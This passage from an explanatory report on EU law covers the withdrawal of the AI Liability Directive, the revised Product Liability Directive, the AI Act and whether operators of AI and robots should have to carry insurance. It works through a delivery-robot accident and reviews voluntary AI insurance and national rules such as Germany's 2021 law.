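In the meantime the Commission had to set up a monitoring programme, and member states had to send it data every year. Its staff planned to use court cases, reports of incidents under the AI Act and a review of how motor insurance was working for self-driving vehicles. For the insurance market they suggested a survey or a workshop, which might not have produced detailed claims data. The lack of such data had been one reason for waiting.

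Article 5 set no threshold, such as an accident rate or a number of unpaid victims, at which the Commission would have to act. The Commission had to attach a legislative proposal to its report only "where appropriate", so a report concluding that no duty to insure was needed would have fulfilled the commitment.

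## The 2025 withdrawal and the rules that remain

On 21 January 2025 Axel Voss, who was steering the AI Liability Directive through Parliament, set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. A six-week consultation opened on 3 February. On 11 February the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, as Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) recounts. The European Parliament's web page tracking the proposal, *AI liability directive*, dates the official withdrawal notice to 6 October 2025.

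The withdrawal removed no duty to insure, only the promise to reconsider one.

### The reasons for the withdrawal

In its work programme, the Commission gives one reason for the withdrawal, "no foreseeable agreement". It will assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach, according to the passage quoted in Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*.

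The Commission had reason to predict a deadlock among national governments. France, Italy and Denmark were among those that repeated their objections at a Council meeting in November 2024, according to press reports summarised in MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*. The objections ranged from the text's complexity for victims to a call for its withdrawal. But the Council had held only preliminary discussions, no vote had confirmed a deadlock, and Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing.

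MEPs also disagreed about the directive. Social Democrats and the radical left supported it, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Voss defended it but was willing to consider dropping it if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states.

Some opponents thought the revised Product Liability Directive made further rules unnecessary for now. Insurance Europe wanted the EU to wait to see how that directive worked, since both it and the proposed AI Liability Directive gave claimants access to evidence and presumptions in their favour. Voss had also worried about overlap in July 2024 but saw enough "loopholes" to continue with the proposal, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, but its opinion appeared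 only in May 2025, so it cannot have caused the withdrawal announced in February.

Bertolini notes that in April 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had proposed many digital rules and needed to simplify them before presenting more. The Commission withdrew 37 proposals in its 2025 work programme, according to Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025).

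The evidence for American influence is mainly timing. JD Vance, the US vice-president, criticised EU regulation at an AI summit in Paris shortly before the Commission announced the withdrawal. Datta and Hartmann (2025) reported in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* that the Commission then added the directive to the withdrawals in the final version of its programme. That addition and the consultation opened eight days before the announcement both suggest a late decision, but neither shows the motive. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that US opposition may have contributed, but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor.

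### Was the withdrawal a mistake?

In *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), the think tank CEPS argued that, with the directive withdrawn, companies would go on facing 27 national liability regimes, which a few American and Chinese giants can manage more easily than European start-ups. It cited a 2020 estimate that new AI liability rules could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy, including wider benefits such as fewer accidents. That figure is several hundred times what the Commission's staff expected from their preferred option in 2022, and it was not an estimate of the directive's effects. CEPS considered the directive too cautious and wanted a directly applicable regulation instead.

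The argument about 27 regimes is also weaker for this directive, which would have changed only how victims prove their claims, so companies would still have needed advice on each country's law. Verfassungsblog therefore concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. Reed Smith, a law firm, disagreed and thought that ordinary civil liability and the revised Product Liability Directive should be enough.

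In a July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini opposed simply withdrawing the directive, because national laws would drift apart and become hard to harmonise later. Bertolini thought adopting it unchanged would be even worse, because courts would often ignore it in favour of familiar national rules, and its existence would discourage the EU from passing something better. Bertolini's first choice was strict liability for high-risk systems, and the second was a fault-based rule that reverses the burden of proof.

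Neither option requires insurance. Bertolini's strict liability rule borrows wording from Article 4 of Parliament's 2020 draft but leaves out its insurance paragraph. Bertolini argues that providers and deployers would most likely insure themselves "as rational agents" and pass the premium on to their customers. This is plausible for a company with substantial assets to protect, but less so for one with little to lose. Bertolini also opposes caps on compensation, since a €2 million cap may be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car. Without a cap, an uninsured firm could face even larger claims that it cannot pay.

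Before the withdrawal, the legal affairs committee commissioned a study from Hacker (2024). *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* criticised the Commission's impact assessment for exploring too few options and abridging its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. Hacker recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other software, and eventually turning it into a regulation on software liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, Hacker also wanted strict liability for harm from systems that the AI Act bans.

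Hacker discussed strict liability combined with compulsory insurance, one of the Commission's 2022 options. It might simplify compensation and make companies bear the costs of their activities, but it might also deter small firms and encourage vexatious claims. MediaLaws criticizes Hacker for proposing no way to balance these effects. Neither the study's official abstract nor Linklaters' summary mentions a recommendation to make insurance compulsory.

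### The revised Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 is now the main EU law on compensation for harm caused by AI. Its articles define software as a product, though they do not use the term "artificial intelligence". When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products released before that date, so neither would have covered products released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December". Robots already on the streets stay under the old directive, so both sets of rules will apply for years.

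The manufacturer is liable for defects in its product, including a defect in a component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The maker of the component is liable too. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and if there is neither, against the company that handles storage and dispatch. A distributor becomes liable only if no responsible firm in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. The operator of a robot is not liable merely for using it, but may count as a manufacturer if it developed the robot for its own use or substantially modified it.

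Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps them in several ways:

- **Evidence:** If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Safety rules and malfunctions:** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
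- **Causation:** Once the defect is established, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- **Complexity:** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for particular products. They cannot escape liability by blaming the lack of a safety update that they were able to supply.

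The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. It does not cap compensation, and neither contracts nor national law may limit it. But the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a victim of biased recruitment software would need another legal basis for a claim. Bertolini expects the directive to remain a marginal source of compensation because litigation is expensive and the new presumptions largely repeat what courts had already established.

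No article of the 2024 Product Liability Directive requires anyone to take out insurance. Article 20 requires the Commission to evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that, and its reports must cover "the availability of product liability insurance". The reports could show whether manufacturers can find cover, but they need not examine operators' insurance or whether cover should be compulsory.

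The directive helps insurers recover what they pay out. Article 5 also covers claims acquired through subrogation, so an operator's insurer could sue the manufacturer and apparently use the same disclosure rules and presumptions as the injured person.

Under Article 8(5), member states "may" use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for victims who go unpaid because no firm can be held liable, or because the liable firms are insolvent or have ceased to exist. Parliament had proposed the idea during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, and had wanted to rule out public funding. The final text says only that the schemes should preferably not use public revenue. The schemes are optional, unlike the guarantee bodies for motor insurance, and cover only people harmed by defective products.

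### What the AI Act contributes

The AI Act imposes duties on companies before harm occurs. It gives individuals a right to complain to the authorities and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation, but no right to claim compensation. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the rules, but the fine does not go to the people the company harmed.

A breach of the AI Act may still help a victim in court. If a robot lacked a safeguard that the Act required, for instance, the court could presume under the revised Product Liability Directive that the robot was defective. But victims cannot yet rely on breaches of most of the duties for high-risk systems, because a 2026 amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

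The Act's only duty to insure applies to notified bodies, the independent organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale, and not to operators. Article 31 requires these bodies to hold liability insurance for that work unless their member state assumes the liability or carries out the checks itself. The policy covers the body's own liability for its assessments, so it would not pay for an accident merely because the body had approved the robot.

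The Act's high-risk category would also be a poor guide to who should have to buy insurance. Parliament's 2020 definition focused on unpredictable harm to strangers, while the Act's list also includes systems for recruitment, education and credit scoring because of their effects on people's rights. But the Act leaves driverless cars largely to vehicle safety law, although Voss had put highly automated vehicles on the first draft of Parliament's list.

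Bertolini adds that the Act's categories rest on policy choices rather than measured risk. Two industrial robots might both use AI to avoid obstacles, yet only one might need independent certification and so count as high-risk. A provider can also conclude that its own system falls outside the high-risk list, as long as it documents why, but an insurer or court might later disagree. Parliament's model would have given clearer answers once its explicit list of machines was complete.

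### The delivery robot under the new rules

Suppose again that a delivery robot drives into a bus queue and causes five people losses of €800,000 each. The robot went on sale after 8 December 2026 in a country that has written the revised directive into its law.

In the first version, the robot's navigation software fails to recognise the queue. The victims can sue the manufacturer and, if a separate firm made the faulty software, that firm too. A robot that drives into a crowd during an ordinary delivery has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way, so the court would presume a defect unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. Careless supervision by the delivery company would not reduce what the manufacturer owed. If the manufacturer is solvent, all five could recover their full €800,000, twice what they would receive if Parliament's cap applied to the whole accident.

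If the manufacturer is an uninsured European start-up with €500,000 and nobody else is liable, each victim receives at most €100,000. The shop that sold the robot does not have to make up the difference, because the manufacturer is known, even though it cannot pay. The victims can receive more only if their country has set up a compensation scheme.

In the second version, the robot is sound, but the delivery company has ignored clear instructions to keep it off icy pavements. Product liability probably does not help, unless the manufacturer should have foreseen this misuse and designed the robot to prevent it. Otherwise, the victims have to rely on national law. A few countries might hold the company strictly liable for a dangerous activity, but elsewhere the victims would normally have to prove fault.

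Suppose they succeed and the court awards them €4 million, but the company has €100,000 and no insurance. Each victim receives at most €20,000. They get nothing under Article 8(5), because the robot was not defective. The AI Liability Directive might have made it easier to link the company's fault to the accident, but the company would still have had only €100,000. Under Parliament's draft, the company's insurer would have paid each victim €400,000 if the company had bought the policy.

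A fast enough robot might already need insurance under the motor insurance directive. Since its 2021 amendment, the directive has covered land vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kg. A robot that cannot exceed walking pace is not covered.

### What companies can insure voluntarily

Companies can buy specialised AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies cover claims by customers and other third parties harmed when a company's AI tool underperforms. After a street accident, though, a delivery company would more likely claim on its general liability policy.

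Some insurers are becoming more cautious about including AI in such policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use such exclusions. European insurers may not follow. An exclusion limited to generative AI might not affect a robot's navigation system, but a broader one could leave the delivery company without cover for this accident.

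If lawmakers made insurance compulsory, they would have to decide whether insurers may use such AI exclusions. In its updated position on the AI Liability Directive, Insurance Europe wanted contractual freedom to continue even if the Commission's review favoured compulsory insurance. If that includes the freedom to exclude AI, a company could meet its duty to insure with a policy that does not compensate anyone its robot harms.

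### National duties to insure

The European Parliament's page on the withdrawn directive lists no replacement. Member states can still act on their own, since the revised Product Liability Directive does not affect national liability rules based on something other than a defect. They could make robot operators strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. It is less clear whether they could require manufacturers to insure their product liability, because Article 3 of the revised directive forbids national rules that diverge from it to provide a different level of protection.

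Germany has already extended compulsory insurance for one kind of AI. A 2021 law allowed cars without a driver on board to operate regularly in defined areas. It amended the Compulsory Insurance Act so that the keeper of such a car must also insure the liability of the person who supervises it remotely. Bertolini cites the law as an example of the fragmentation that EU rules should prevent. But the law avoids one of the main difficulties the Commission faced in 2022, because it applies to a clearly defined machine. Germany registers a car only if the keeper can prove that it is insured, so the authorities already have a way to check.
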